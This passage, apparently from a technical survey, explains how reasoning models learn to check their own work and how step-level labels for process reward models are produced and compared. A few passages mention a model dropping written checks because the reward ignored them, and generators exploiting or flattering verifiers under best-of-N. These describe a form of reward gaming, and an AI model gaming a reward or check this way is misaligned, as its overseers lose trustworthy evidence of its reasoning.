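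Next they looked for the habits in pretraining text. They used a larger Qwen model to search 200,000 randomly chosen documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. Verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. From OpenWebMath, the team compiled 8.3 million tokens of text that showed the four habits and a control set of the same size that showed few of them. They then used the larger model to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the text with the habits and the same reinforcement learning, but the control text helped much less.

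The control rules out the format and the rewriter's general ability as explanations for the difference, because the same model rewrote both sets. But the instructions for rewriting the enriched text explicitly asked for the habits, so some of the checking may have come from the rewriter rather than the original text. The experiment also doesn't explain where Qwen got its habits. Xu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's pretraining included instruction data (examples of tasks with responses), which is one possible source.

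These results come from two small models and one game, in which trying combinations and backtracking is an unusually good strategy. Gandhi and colleagues expect the most useful habits to vary between tasks such as programming and creative writing. The models checked their own work, so the results apply only indirectly to a second model that reads another model's work.

Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without commenting on them. The reward depended on the answer and the format, so the model could drop its written checks without losing reward.

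### Self-correction from ordinary web text

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* provides evidence that ordinary text is less deficient than this suggests. Essential AI tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2 models, saved at different points during pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. Each snapshot was given questions with flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer, usually followed by the word "Wait,", and had to reach the right answer anyway. The questions came from six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, for a total of 240 combinations of snapshot and dataset.

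The models recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations when the researchers had planted errors in the reasoning, and in 154 when the flawed reasoning was the model's own. After only 198 billion tokens of training, one snapshot of the 7-billion-weight model continued with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected its answer. Accuracy after planted errors also rose steadily with the amount of pretraining.

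However, recovering once is a very easy standard to meet, since a snapshot that fixed one solution out of several thousand would pass. A right answer also counted as implicit reflection when the model never mentioned the mistake, so a model that ignored the flawed reasoning and solved the problem again would get credit. And the word "Wait," strongly hints that something is wrong.

When models tried to correct their own mistakes on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, longer pretraining correlated strongly with how often a model said it had made a mistake (0.75), but only weakly with how often it reached the right answer (0.26). The models apparently learned to announce errors well before they learned to fix them. Essential AI deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those that every snapshot of a given size had got wrong, so the gap between planted errors and the models' own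 errors is not a fair measure of which kind is easier to correct.

The two studies are compatible. An infrequent pattern can still occur often enough in 4 trillion tokens for a model to learn it in some form. Gandhi's experiment tested whether the small models used the habit without a prompt, and often enough for reinforcement learning to build on it, whereas OLMo-2 usually had a prompt. Models seem to learn something about correcting mistakes from web text, but not always enough to do it reliably without a prompt.

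### Putting mistakes into the training text

If authors delete their mistakes, one remedy is to put mistakes back in. Ye and colleagues did this with iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The arithmetic is easy, and the most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before finding the numbers it depends on. In the baker's problem, an example would be trying to calculate the number of rolls in each basket before the number left over.

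At the start of each solution sentence, a program inserted a mistake with a fixed probability. The mistake named a quantity that could not yet be calculated, and the program followed it with a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct sentence. The researchers trained some models on this text and others on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions. Because the mistakes made solutions longer, the models trained on text with mistakes saw fewer problems.

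The models still did much better. When the training text had a mistake probability of 50%, accuracy on problems that needed 23 operations rose from 78% to 94%, although the training problems needed at most 15. The models also didn't learn to make more mistakes. When the mistake probability was 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per solution on average, even on long problems. The correct next step was still more common in the training text than any particular wrong one, so the models mostly wrote correct steps and corrected the mistakes they made.

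The timing of this training mattered. Ye and colleagues could not use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, to add the skill to a model pretrained on error-free text. Updating all the weights worked with enough examples, but this amounts to more pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues needed only 1,000 fine-tuning examples. One likely reason is that Llama had already seen some corrections in web text, while Ye's models had seen none. Gandhi's models also went through reinforcement learning afterwards, which could strengthen a weak habit.

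### Inserting thoughts and rearranging attempts

Other researchers have tried to restore the missing thoughts. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the beginning of a document, up to a randomly chosen word, and asked it to reason about what the next word should be. Because the model could not see the next word, it had to reason towards it rather than explain it afterwards. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the reasoning with the actual word and cleaned up the reasoning. The resulting text had about 70,000 inserted thoughts among 8 million tokens.

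Five models trained on this text scored 2.7 to 9 percentage points higher, averaged over four reasoning tests, than the same models trained on the original documents. On GSM8K, LLaMA3-8B's score rose from 17% to 40%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 14% to 12%.

Tan and colleagues inserted thoughts during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final training for particular tasks. First, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b added thoughts to web pages and mathematical text, and Llama-3-8B learned to imitate the result. In a second stage, Llama wrote its own thoughts and then continued the document. gpt-oss-120b compared the continuation with the original text and gave a reward of 1 if they were close enough. The researchers then used ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematical questions with known answers.

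| Mid-training before the final reinforcement learning | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Original text | 0.16 |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 0.35 |
| Text with inserted thoughts, then rewards for useful thoughts | 0.38 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the inserted thoughts. Some of it may come from knowledge that the much larger model put into them. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because it has no control in which that model rewrote the text without adding reasoning.

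The method helped Qwen3-8B less, since that model was already good at reasoning. Before any final training, its average over the same five tests fell from 0.59 to 0.43 after it learned to imitate the inserted thoughts, and recovered to 0.60 only after the second stage. (These averages are calculated from the individual test scores; the paper's own averages are lower but follow the same pattern.) Adding thoughts to text seems to help most when a model isn't already in the habit of reasoning.

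*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) applies the same approach to far more text. After mid-training on 100 billion tokens of text with added thoughts, a Llama model with 3 billion weights gained about 15 points on AIME24, a hard American competition for secondary-school students. The baseline model had skipped mid-training, so some of the gain may come from the extra text.

Inserted thoughts fill gaps in finished arguments but don't restore the mistakes the author deleted. A model trained on this text therefore learns more about reasoning in general than about checking.

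A model's own attempts are a more direct source of mistakes. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) sample solutions from a model and rearrange them into examples of checking and retrying, without help from a stronger model. They can place a failed attempt before a successful one, for instance, to show trying again. Fine-tuning on these examples lowered the model's performance at first, but after reinforcement learning it did better on harder versions of the task than a model that had skipped the fine-tuning, and it lost less ability on unrelated tasks. *SkillFactory* calls the examples "silver" because they may contain flaws, which apparently did not stop the model from learning the skills.

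### Demonstrations are easier to synthesise than labels

Synthetic data helps most with the shortage of demonstrations, because a demonstration can be useful even when it is wrong. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama only on solutions that showed useful reasoning habits but reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, the model did as well as one fine-tuned on correct solutions. The experiment still depended on reliable verdicts, which came from the program that checked the Countdown answers. Few tasks outside games, mathematics and programming have such a program.

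Ye and colleagues found another easy way to produce demonstrations of correcting mistakes. Their program took a later step from a correct solution, inserted it too early as a mistake, and then corrected it. This worked nearly as well as using carefully constructed mistakes and required no understanding of the solution. But some steps can come in either order, so the inserted step was sometimes valid. This does little harm in a demonstration, because the model still learns to go back and continue correctly. But a verifier trained on data that labels these valid steps as mistakes would learn to reject correct work.

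A language model can also write verdicts, but they may be wrong. Ye and colleagues gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o a puzzle about boxes inside boxes, and it left box K out of the weight of box L. When they asked it to check that line against the problem, it copied out the sentence that puts box K inside box L and still concluded that its calculation was correct. In Xu's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.48, and in about a quarter of cases it accepted a thought that a human rejected.

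The thoughts in Xu's data were still useful as demonstrations. Even without the clean-up, LLaMA3-8B scored 34% on GSM8K after training on them, twice its score after training on the original text. Errors in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts would do more harm to a verifier trained on those verdicts, because it would learn the errors as its standard of correctness.

Small error rates matter a lot in long solutions. Ye and colleagues trained a detector to tell whether their model was about to calculate a quantity too early. The program that generated the problems supplied perfect labels, and one version of the detector reached 99% accuracy with only 0.25% of the usual training data. If errors were independent, a detector with 99% accuracy per step would misjudge at least one step in about 21% of 23-step solutions (1 − 0.99²³). When the model used the detector to decide whether to rewrite a step, its accuracy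 on 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. With a perfect detector and up to 50 retries, its accuracy reached 87%.

Synthetic labels can be trustworthy when the method that creates an example also determines its label. The iGSM program, for example, can determine which quantities are ready to calculate. Tan and colleagues trained a judge of writing quality with a looser version of this method. They asked a model to make the ending of a passage worse, then labelled the original as better. Such labels are easy to produce, but they cover only the kinds of flaws that someone thought to plant, and real generators may produce other flaws.

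Tan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they train a model to judge its own answers. They write that imitating a stronger judge teaches the model to produce judgements that resemble the judge's but may not be correct. Where they had reliable labels, they therefore rewarded the model for reaching the right verdict instead. In mathematics, a program produced those labels by comparing the final answer with a key, so the labels applied to whole solutions rather than individual steps.

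## How can step labels be produced without human graders?

A program can compare a final answer with a key using very little computation, but this gives only one label for the whole solution. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used such checks to label single steps. They cut a solution off after the step in question and had a model, the completer, finish it several times. The step is probably sound if most of these rollouts reach the known answer, while something has probably gone wrong by that point if none do. This is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability from random samples.

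The count of successful rollouts can become a label in two ways:

- The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the known answer.
- The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches it, and 0 if none does.

Suppose the completer writes eight rollouts that continue the baker's solution after its third step, 72 − 40 = 36. Six divide 36 by 4 and get 9. The other two correct the subtraction and get 8, which matches the answer key. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25. The hard label is 1, so the step enters the training data as correct, although any human grader would reject it.

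Wang and colleagues built their training data from about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with eight rollouts for every step. To test the labels, they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts by a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the hand labels on 86% of steps. Older automatic methods, which matched steps against a reference solution, agreed on 61% to 76%. The sample is small, though, and GSM8K problems are easy.

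With more than four rollouts, the hard labels became less accurate. A single successful rollout is enough to pass a step, so extra rollouts give a flawed step more chances to pass. If each rollout from a flawed step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer anyway, the step passes 34% of the time with four rollouts and 57% of the time with eight. But extra rollouts help with a sound step that is hard to continue. If only 10% of rollouts from it succeed, the hard label wrongly rejects it 66% of the time with four rollouts and 43% of the time with eight.

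Verifiers trained on these labels worked well by the standards of 2023. When a DeepSeek generator wrote 256 solutions to each MATH test problem, the PRM's choice was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. The PRM also did better than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attributed this to their dataset being four times larger and to PRM800K containing solutions from GPT-4 rather than from the open models they were testing.

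### Finding the first error by halving the solution

Running eight rollouts after each of 16 steps requires 128 rollouts for one solution. Much of this work is unnecessary, because a PRM needs labels only up to the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore defines one training label per solution, the position of its first wrong step.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, find this position by binary search. They run rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any succeed, they take the first half to be correct and look for the error in the second half; if all fail, they look in the first. Suppose that a 16-step solution first goes wrong at step 11:

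| Round | Rollouts start after | Result | Steps that may hold the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 8 | Some succeed | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | Step 12 | All fail | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | Step 10 | Some succeed | 11 and 12 |
| 4 | Step 11 | All fail | 11 |

Four rounds of eight rollouts make 32, a quarter of the original number. The reduction is greater for solutions with more steps, since doubling the number of steps adds only one round. With *k* rollouts per check and *M* steps, the number of rollouts grows as *k* log *M* instead of *kM*.

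The search depends on every check being right. If one rollout in the second round had recovered from the mistake, the search would have moved to steps 13 to 16 and marked one of those as the mistake, and no later round would have returned to step 11. Labelling every step separately is also prone to such errors, but a wrong label at step 12 does not change the label at step 11.

Luo and colleagues' algorithm, OmegaPRM, also reuses rollouts. It stores them all in a tree and starts new searches from those that failed even though most others from the same point succeeded. The idea comes from Lightman's "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. A mistake that the generator usually avoids should be useful to learn from. With the same computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step separately. Halving alone saves only a factor of four on a 16-step solution,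 so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reuse.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The paper's abstract reports that Gemini Pro's score on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, but a plain majority vote among 64 solutions already reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Weighting them by the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K added two problems to the majority-vote result.

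### What the labels measure

A rollout label estimates the chance that a particular completer will reach the right answer from a given point, which is not the same as whether the last step is correct. The two usually agree, but they differ when the completer recovers from an error, as in the baker's problem, or fails after a sound step.

On hard problems, rollouts often fail even after a correct step. The first line of a solution to an olympiad problem may only define a variable, and do so correctly, yet all eight rollouts may fail because the completer cannot solve the problem. The line then gets a hard label of 0, which trains the verifier to reject a correct step. A stronger completer would fail less often, but it would also repair more mistakes, which could cause more flawed steps to be labeled correct.

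The same step can therefore get different labels from different completers. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that labels were much worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions. This makes the method less useful for labeling new problems.

The answer check adds its own errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that programs which match answers by fixed rules do not reliably recognize equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". If the answer key uses one form and the rollouts use the other, correct rollouts can be counted as failures, which lowers the labels of the sound steps before them. Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the soft label will typically be off by about 0.18.

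Zhang and colleagues note that a chance of eventual success is still useful to a search procedure that must decide which partial solution to continue. But such scores should be combined differently. Multiplying step scores makes sense when each is the probability that one more step is correct. If each is the chance of eventual success, three successive scores of 0.5 mean that the solution's chance stayed at 50%, and multiplying them to get 0.125 counts the same doubt three times. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score, and report that this works better for verifiers trained on rollouts. Their detailed results are less clear-cut. When the verifier released with *Math-Shepherd* chose among eight solutions, accuracy was 64.1% with the last score, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum.

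### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, first tried to train a PRM on rollout labels at a large scale. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each and ran eight rollouts from every step. The resulting PRMs were no better than majority voting at choosing answers, and much worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on the far smaller PRM800K dataset.

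To find out why, the team compared three sources of labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by rollouts and once with a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which analysed each solution paragraph by paragraph and stopped at the first error. The human labels came from PRM800K. The table below gives the accuracy in choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, followed by the score on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step.

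| Source of labels | Solutions | Right answer chosen | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, although they were the fewest and covered only MATH problems. However, they described solutions from a different generator, which weakens this comparison. Comparing rollouts with the judge is fairer because both labelled the same solutions.

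Which labels worked better depended on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, rollout labels gave the best ProcessBench score, 74.0 against 60.9 for the judge's labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, rollout labels scored 19.8 and the judge's labels scored 36.1. The verifier trained on rollout labels accepted only 54% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. This would fit the explanation that failed rollouts on hard problems taught the verifier to reject sound steps.

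The team then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filtering reduced the compute needed for training but not for labelling, because both methods still had to process every solution.

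Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better after filtering. The team also tried stricter hard labels, which required more than one success, and performance at both finding errors and choosing answers fell as the requirement rose. The best rule required only one success, so a step with two successes in eight still counted as correct. This suggests that wrongly rejecting sound steps probably did more harm than wrongly accepting flawed ones.

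Two other groups got different results. In Luo and colleagues' test, a PRM classified single steps correctly 70.1% of the time when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the two. The three groups used different completers, problems and filters, so there is no general reason to prefer either kind of label.

For their final verifiers, Zhang and colleagues combined hard labels with the agreement filter on a larger dataset. The 7-billion-weight version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger judge that had helped to label its data scored 61.2 when tested directly. The small verifier probably did better because rollouts and the judge make different mistakes, and requiring them to agree removes many of both. It also beat majority voting at choosing answers, by 67.6% to 66.2%. *PRPO* (2026), which trains generators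 on a mixture of step and outcome rewards, takes its step rewards from this model.

#### How best-of-N can flatter a verifier

In the Qwen data, the labels that were worst for finding errors were best for choosing answers. This fits the flaw already described, that best-of-N counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning is faulty. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of correct answers by hand and found that faulty reasoning was more common among them as the problems got harder.

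Many verifiers miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, 259 solutions to Omni-MATH problems reach the right answer but contain at least one wrong step. A Qwen model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 1.2% of these solutions, and one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%. The new 7-billion-parameter verifier located it in 56.0%.

Some PRMs had in effect become ORMs. In four of the published PRMs the team examined, the last step of a solution received the lowest score more than 40% of the time. That step usually states the final answer, and under the product and minimum rules the lowest score largely determines how a solution ranks. These PRMs therefore often ranked solutions by their final answers, whatever scores they gave to the reasoning. Developers who tune a PRM only for best-of-N may unknowingly push it in this direction.

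### Step rewards without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid rollouts from individual steps altogether. They train an ORM on final answers and read the step rewards out of it. The method works because of the way they define the ORM's score. It uses two language models that start out identical. One, the reference model, stays fixed, and training changes the other. The score of a solution *y* is

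*r*(*y*) = β log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)],

where π(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole text, π_ref(*y*) is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant (0.05 in the experiments). In the simplest version, a standard function squeezes this score into the range from 0 to 1, and training uses the ordinary ORM loss. The trained model thus learns to give solutions with right answers a higher probability than the reference model does, and solutions with wrong answers a lower one.

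A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, each given what came before. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score splits into one term per step:

*r*ₜ = β log [π(*y*ₜ | earlier steps) / π_ref(*y*ₜ | earlier steps)].

This term is the implicit process reward of step *t*. Suppose that, after "72 − 40 =", the reference model gives "36" a probability of 0.10 and the trained model gives it 0.02. The reward for writing "36" is then 0.05 × log(0.02/0.10) ≈ −0.08. If the probability of "32" rises from 0.85 in the reference model to 0.95 in the trained model, the reward for writing "32" is about +0.006.

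Any sum can be split into terms, so something more has to show that these terms are informative. Let *q*ₜ be the total of the rewards up to step *t*. Yuan and colleagues prove that

*q*ₜ = β log E[exp(*r*(*y*)/β)],

where E is the average over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. The proof is short. By definition, exp(*r*(*y*)/β) is the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*), which is the ratio for the first *t* steps multiplied by the ratio for the rest. To average the ratio for the rest, one weights each possible ending by its reference probability. That probability cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the trained model's probabilities over all endings, which is 1. Only the ratio for the first *t* steps remains, and β times its logarithm is *q*ₜ.

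The running total is therefore a kind of average of the final scores that the solution might still receive. Rollouts can only estimate this average by sampling. The reward for a step is how much it changes the total. The average approaches the ordinary mean, which corresponds to the soft label, when the constant β is very large, and the maximum, which corresponds to the hard label, when β is very small.

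However, the theorem describes the scores that the trained model would give and doesn't show that they are accurate. It holds for any pair of models, even if one of them has learned nothing from training. The quality of the step rewards depends on how well the ORM has learned to recognise right answers. Step rewards also have the main limitation of rollouts, which is that they measure the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of a step.

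Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematical problems. They tested it by best-of-N with three generators and pools of 4, 16 and 64 solutions. The best implicit PRM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the version with the ordinary ORM loss and 47.8% for their reproduction of *Math-Shepherd*. The reproduction took about 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the version with the ordinary loss. The choice of training objective mattered, since one variant averaged only 45.7%. Further training on step labels from rollouts did not improve results, which may mean that step labels add nothing here or that these labels were too noisy to help.

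All of these results come from best-of-N tests. Zhang and colleagues tested two published verifiers of this type, both called EurusPRM, on ProcessBench. The two verifiers scored 31.2 and 31.3, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. They accepted fewer than half of the flawless GSM8K solutions and chose the right answer less often than any other verifier in the comparison. Judging steps by implicit reward may put these verifiers at a disadvantage, because an implicit reward isn't a probability of correctness. Even so, the results give little reason to trust implicit rewards for locating errors.

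The method was designed to use few resources, which matters most during reinforcement learning, when the generator keeps changing. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) describes PRIME, a training method in which the generator writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. PRIME uses the results both to reward the generator and to update the implicit PRM. The PRM therefore keeps learning from the generator's latest solutions and needs no separate training phase. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME adds the step rewards to the outcome reward and compares each solution with the others for the same problem.

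PRIME was applied to a fine-tuned version of a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights, and improved on that version by 15.1% on average across several reasoning benchmarks. The final model surpassed Qwen's instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with a tenth of its training data. The developers report on the Hugging Face page for the released model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, that the average score rose from 32.2 to 48.9. They used no data to train a separate reward model, whereas Qwen used 618,000 examples. The gains were measured between the model before reinforcement learning and the model after it, so they include whatever the outcome rewards would have achieved without the step rewards.

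PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents, which are models that act over many turns. It trains the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts at the same task, which requires only a judgment of which attempt went better. The PRM then gives each action its own reward.

### Labels from formal tools and fixed rules

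Rollouts and implicit rewards infer a step's quality from the final outcome, but software can sometimes check the step itself. Zheng and colleagues describe FoVer, which uses the formal tools Z3 and Isabelle to produce training data with accurate step labels. Z3 determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, and Isabelle checks formal proofs.

A tool like Z3 can test a step by looking for a counterexample. For the baker's subtraction, one would enter four statements: there were 72 rolls, the baker sold 40, the remainder is the difference, and the remainder is not 36. The solver finds that all four hold if the remainder is 32, so the step doesn't follow. If the step had been "32 rolls left", the last statement would have been that the remainder is not 32, and the solver would have found no way to satisfy all four.

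Such a label requires no known answer and doesn't depend on whether anyone can finish the solution, but it does require a faithful translation of the step into formal language. Arithmetic and logic puzzles are easy to translate, but a sentence such as "by symmetry, we may assume that *a* is the largest" is much harder. Programming is an intermediate case, because the code is already in a formal language. Zheng and colleagues mention CodePRM, which derives its step labels from the results of running programs.

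Some professions have written rules that can serve a similar purpose. Before medical reviewers combine the results of several clinical trials, they assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Guidelines break this assessment into smaller questions and specify which answers lead to which rating. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) use these rules to reward a language model's intermediate decisions during reinforcement learning. They call the method a verifiable process reward model, although deterministic programs do the checking instead of a trained network.

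*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, sets out the decision rules as maps. The map for selective reporting includes questions about multiple outcome measurements and multiple analyses of the data. Suppose a model answers that the researchers picked their result from several analyses, but then rates the risk as low. A program that applies the rules can reject this rating without reading the trial. An outcome check would reward the model if the experts had also chosen "low" for some other reason.

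Pronesti and colleagues report F1 scores up to 20% higher than those of the best existing models. F1 combines the share of positive judgements that are correct with the share of true cases found. The gain over training on final ratings alone was 6.5%, which is a better measure of the effect of step checking. The model's intermediate decisions also agreed much better with its final ratings.

With fixed rules, there is no neural judge for the generator to exploit, which was one reason for developing the method. But the rules only link answers to a rating and can't establish that the answers are true. A model could misread the trial at the start and still follow every rule. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* therefore separately tests whether a rating is based on the right passages in the trial report or is a lucky guess.

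### Comparing the sources of labels

| Source of step feedback | Main cost | Typical errors | Known answer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Skilled reading of every step | Oversights and disagreements | No, though it helps |
| Rollouts from every step | 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution | Repaired errors pass; sound steps on hard problems fail | Yes |
| Rollouts with binary search | 32 rollouts for a 16-step solution | The same, and one bad check misplaces the error | Yes |
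| Model judge | One detailed analysis per solution | Mistakes the judge cannot see | No |
| Agreement of rollouts and judge | Both methods, with over half the solutions discarded in the first Qwen test | Mistakes that both methods share | Yes |
| Implicit rewards | One answer check per solution; usually two models to run when scoring | Steps gain or lose credit for the prospects they create | Yes, or another verdict on the outcome |
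| Formal tools | Translation into a formal language | Mistranslation | No |
| Fixed rules | Writing the rules once for each task | Misread evidence and gaps in the rules | Not to check that a decision follows the rules |

Rollouts give good labels for school mathematics with a modest amount of compute, because answer keys exist and the completer rarely fails after a correct step. For competition problems, the Qwen results suggest using a judge as well. Implicit rewards make most sense when the labels must be updated as the generator changes and nobody needs to locate the exact error in a solution.

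The need for a known answer is the most serious restriction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used as it stands on open-ended tasks. Without an answer key, formal rules or human graders, only the model judge can label the steps, and nothing independent checks its labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. A judge and a generator from the same model family, for example, may well overlook the same mistakes.

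Another way to cope with noisy labels is to depend on them less. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that precise labels matter so much because most PRMs learn to reproduce each label separately. It proposes training the PRM to rank better steps above worse ones instead, using additional bad examples that require no new human labels. Verifiers that reason in writing before giving a score, such as ThinkPRM, can also be trained with relatively few step labels.

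## What is gained when a checker writes out its criticism?

Most of the ORMs and PRMs described so far read a solution and output numbers. These scoring verifiers use a fixed amount of computation on a solution, however hard its steps are to check, and a person who sees a score of 0.2 doesn't learn what is wrong. A generative verifier writes an assessment before its verdict, so it can redo a calculation in writing and use the result to judge the step.

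Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, compared verifiers that only give a score with generative verifiers, which write out their criticism first. In one example, Tim replaces his $60 cable package with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both. The model being checked missed the word "each", priced the pair at $8 and answered that Tim saves $42. The scoring verifier gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier calculated that the two services cost $20, or $16 after the discount, marked the step incorrect and gave the solution 0.0015.

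### Turning a written verdict into a score

Best-of-N needs finer distinctions than "Yes" and "No", because many solutions would tie. After the verifier has written its critique, a program therefore adds the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and reads off the probability that the model gives to the token "Yes". For a problem *x*, a solution *y* and a critique *v*, this is

score = *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*).

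A second critique may notice something that the first one missed, so the DeepMind team sampled *K* critiques of the same solution and averaged the results:

score = (1/*K*) Σ *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*ᵢ), summed over *i* = 1, …, *K*.

Suppose a verifier writes four critiques of the baker's solution. In three, it catches the bad subtraction and gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. In the fourth, it misses the error and gives 0.96. The average is 0.26. If it had written only one critique, the solution would have had a one in four chance of ranking near the top. Averaging helps less when the critiques share a mistake, for example because the verifier misreads the problem in the same way every time.

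### What the first generative verifiers gained

To get training data, the DeepMind team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write critiques of solutions to GSM8K problems. They trained smaller, open Gemma models to predict the critiques and verdicts token by token, as in ordinary language-model training. Also training the verifier to imitate some correct solutions made it better at checking, but including too many made it worse.

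The paper's abstract reports that best-of-N raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The 73% is the generator's accuracy with a single answer, so the gain includes what any decent verifier would have added. The mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, allow a fairer comparison of the two verifiers, which had both trained only on school arithmetic.

| Subject | Single answer | Scoring verifier | Generative verifier |
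|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement on the easier subjects comes from having a verifier at all. Writing critiques adds half a point on elementary mathematics and 3.5 points on abstract algebra.

The team also trained a version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a critique first. It did about as well as the scoring verifier or slightly better, so the gain comes mainly from the written reasoning. The quality of the training critiques also matters. On two word puzzles, where a program could write flawless critiques, the generative verifier chose answers almost as well as a perfect verifier would have.

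Writing critiques reduces the generator's computation but adds much more to the verifier's. On competition problems from MATH, the generative verifier needed only five candidate solutions to match the scoring verifier's choice among 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. But with the team's usual 32 critiques per solution, the generative verifier would write 160 critiques, while the scoring verifier reads 32 solutions once each.

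### ThinkPRM: a step verifier from 1,000 examples

By 2025, developers had released open models that reason at length, which were a natural starting point for verifiers. Such a model will check a solution when asked, but *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found this unreliable. Some models got stuck in loops, or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Changing a few words in the instruction could shift the results by three or four points.

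Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this by training on a small set of good examples. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, reviewed solutions from PRM800K and marked each step correct or incorrect. A program kept only the reviews that were no longer than 4,096 tokens, gave a readable verdict on every step, and agreed with the human label each time. The final training set had 1,000 reviews, averaging about 1,000 tokens each, with verdicts on roughly 8,000 steps in total.

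The team fine-tuned four reasoning models on these reviews and called the resulting verifiers ThinkPRM. The largest took 4.5 hours to train on a single graphics processor. To score a solution, ThinkPRM writes a review, a program adds "Is the solution correct?", and the score is

*P*(yes) / [*P*(yes) + *P*(no)].

The next table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench's olympiad problems before and after this training. These scores measure only whether the overall verdict on a solution is right, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ProcessBench scores for finding the first wrong step. Random guessing scores 39.1.

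| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable reviews before | Unusable reviews after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
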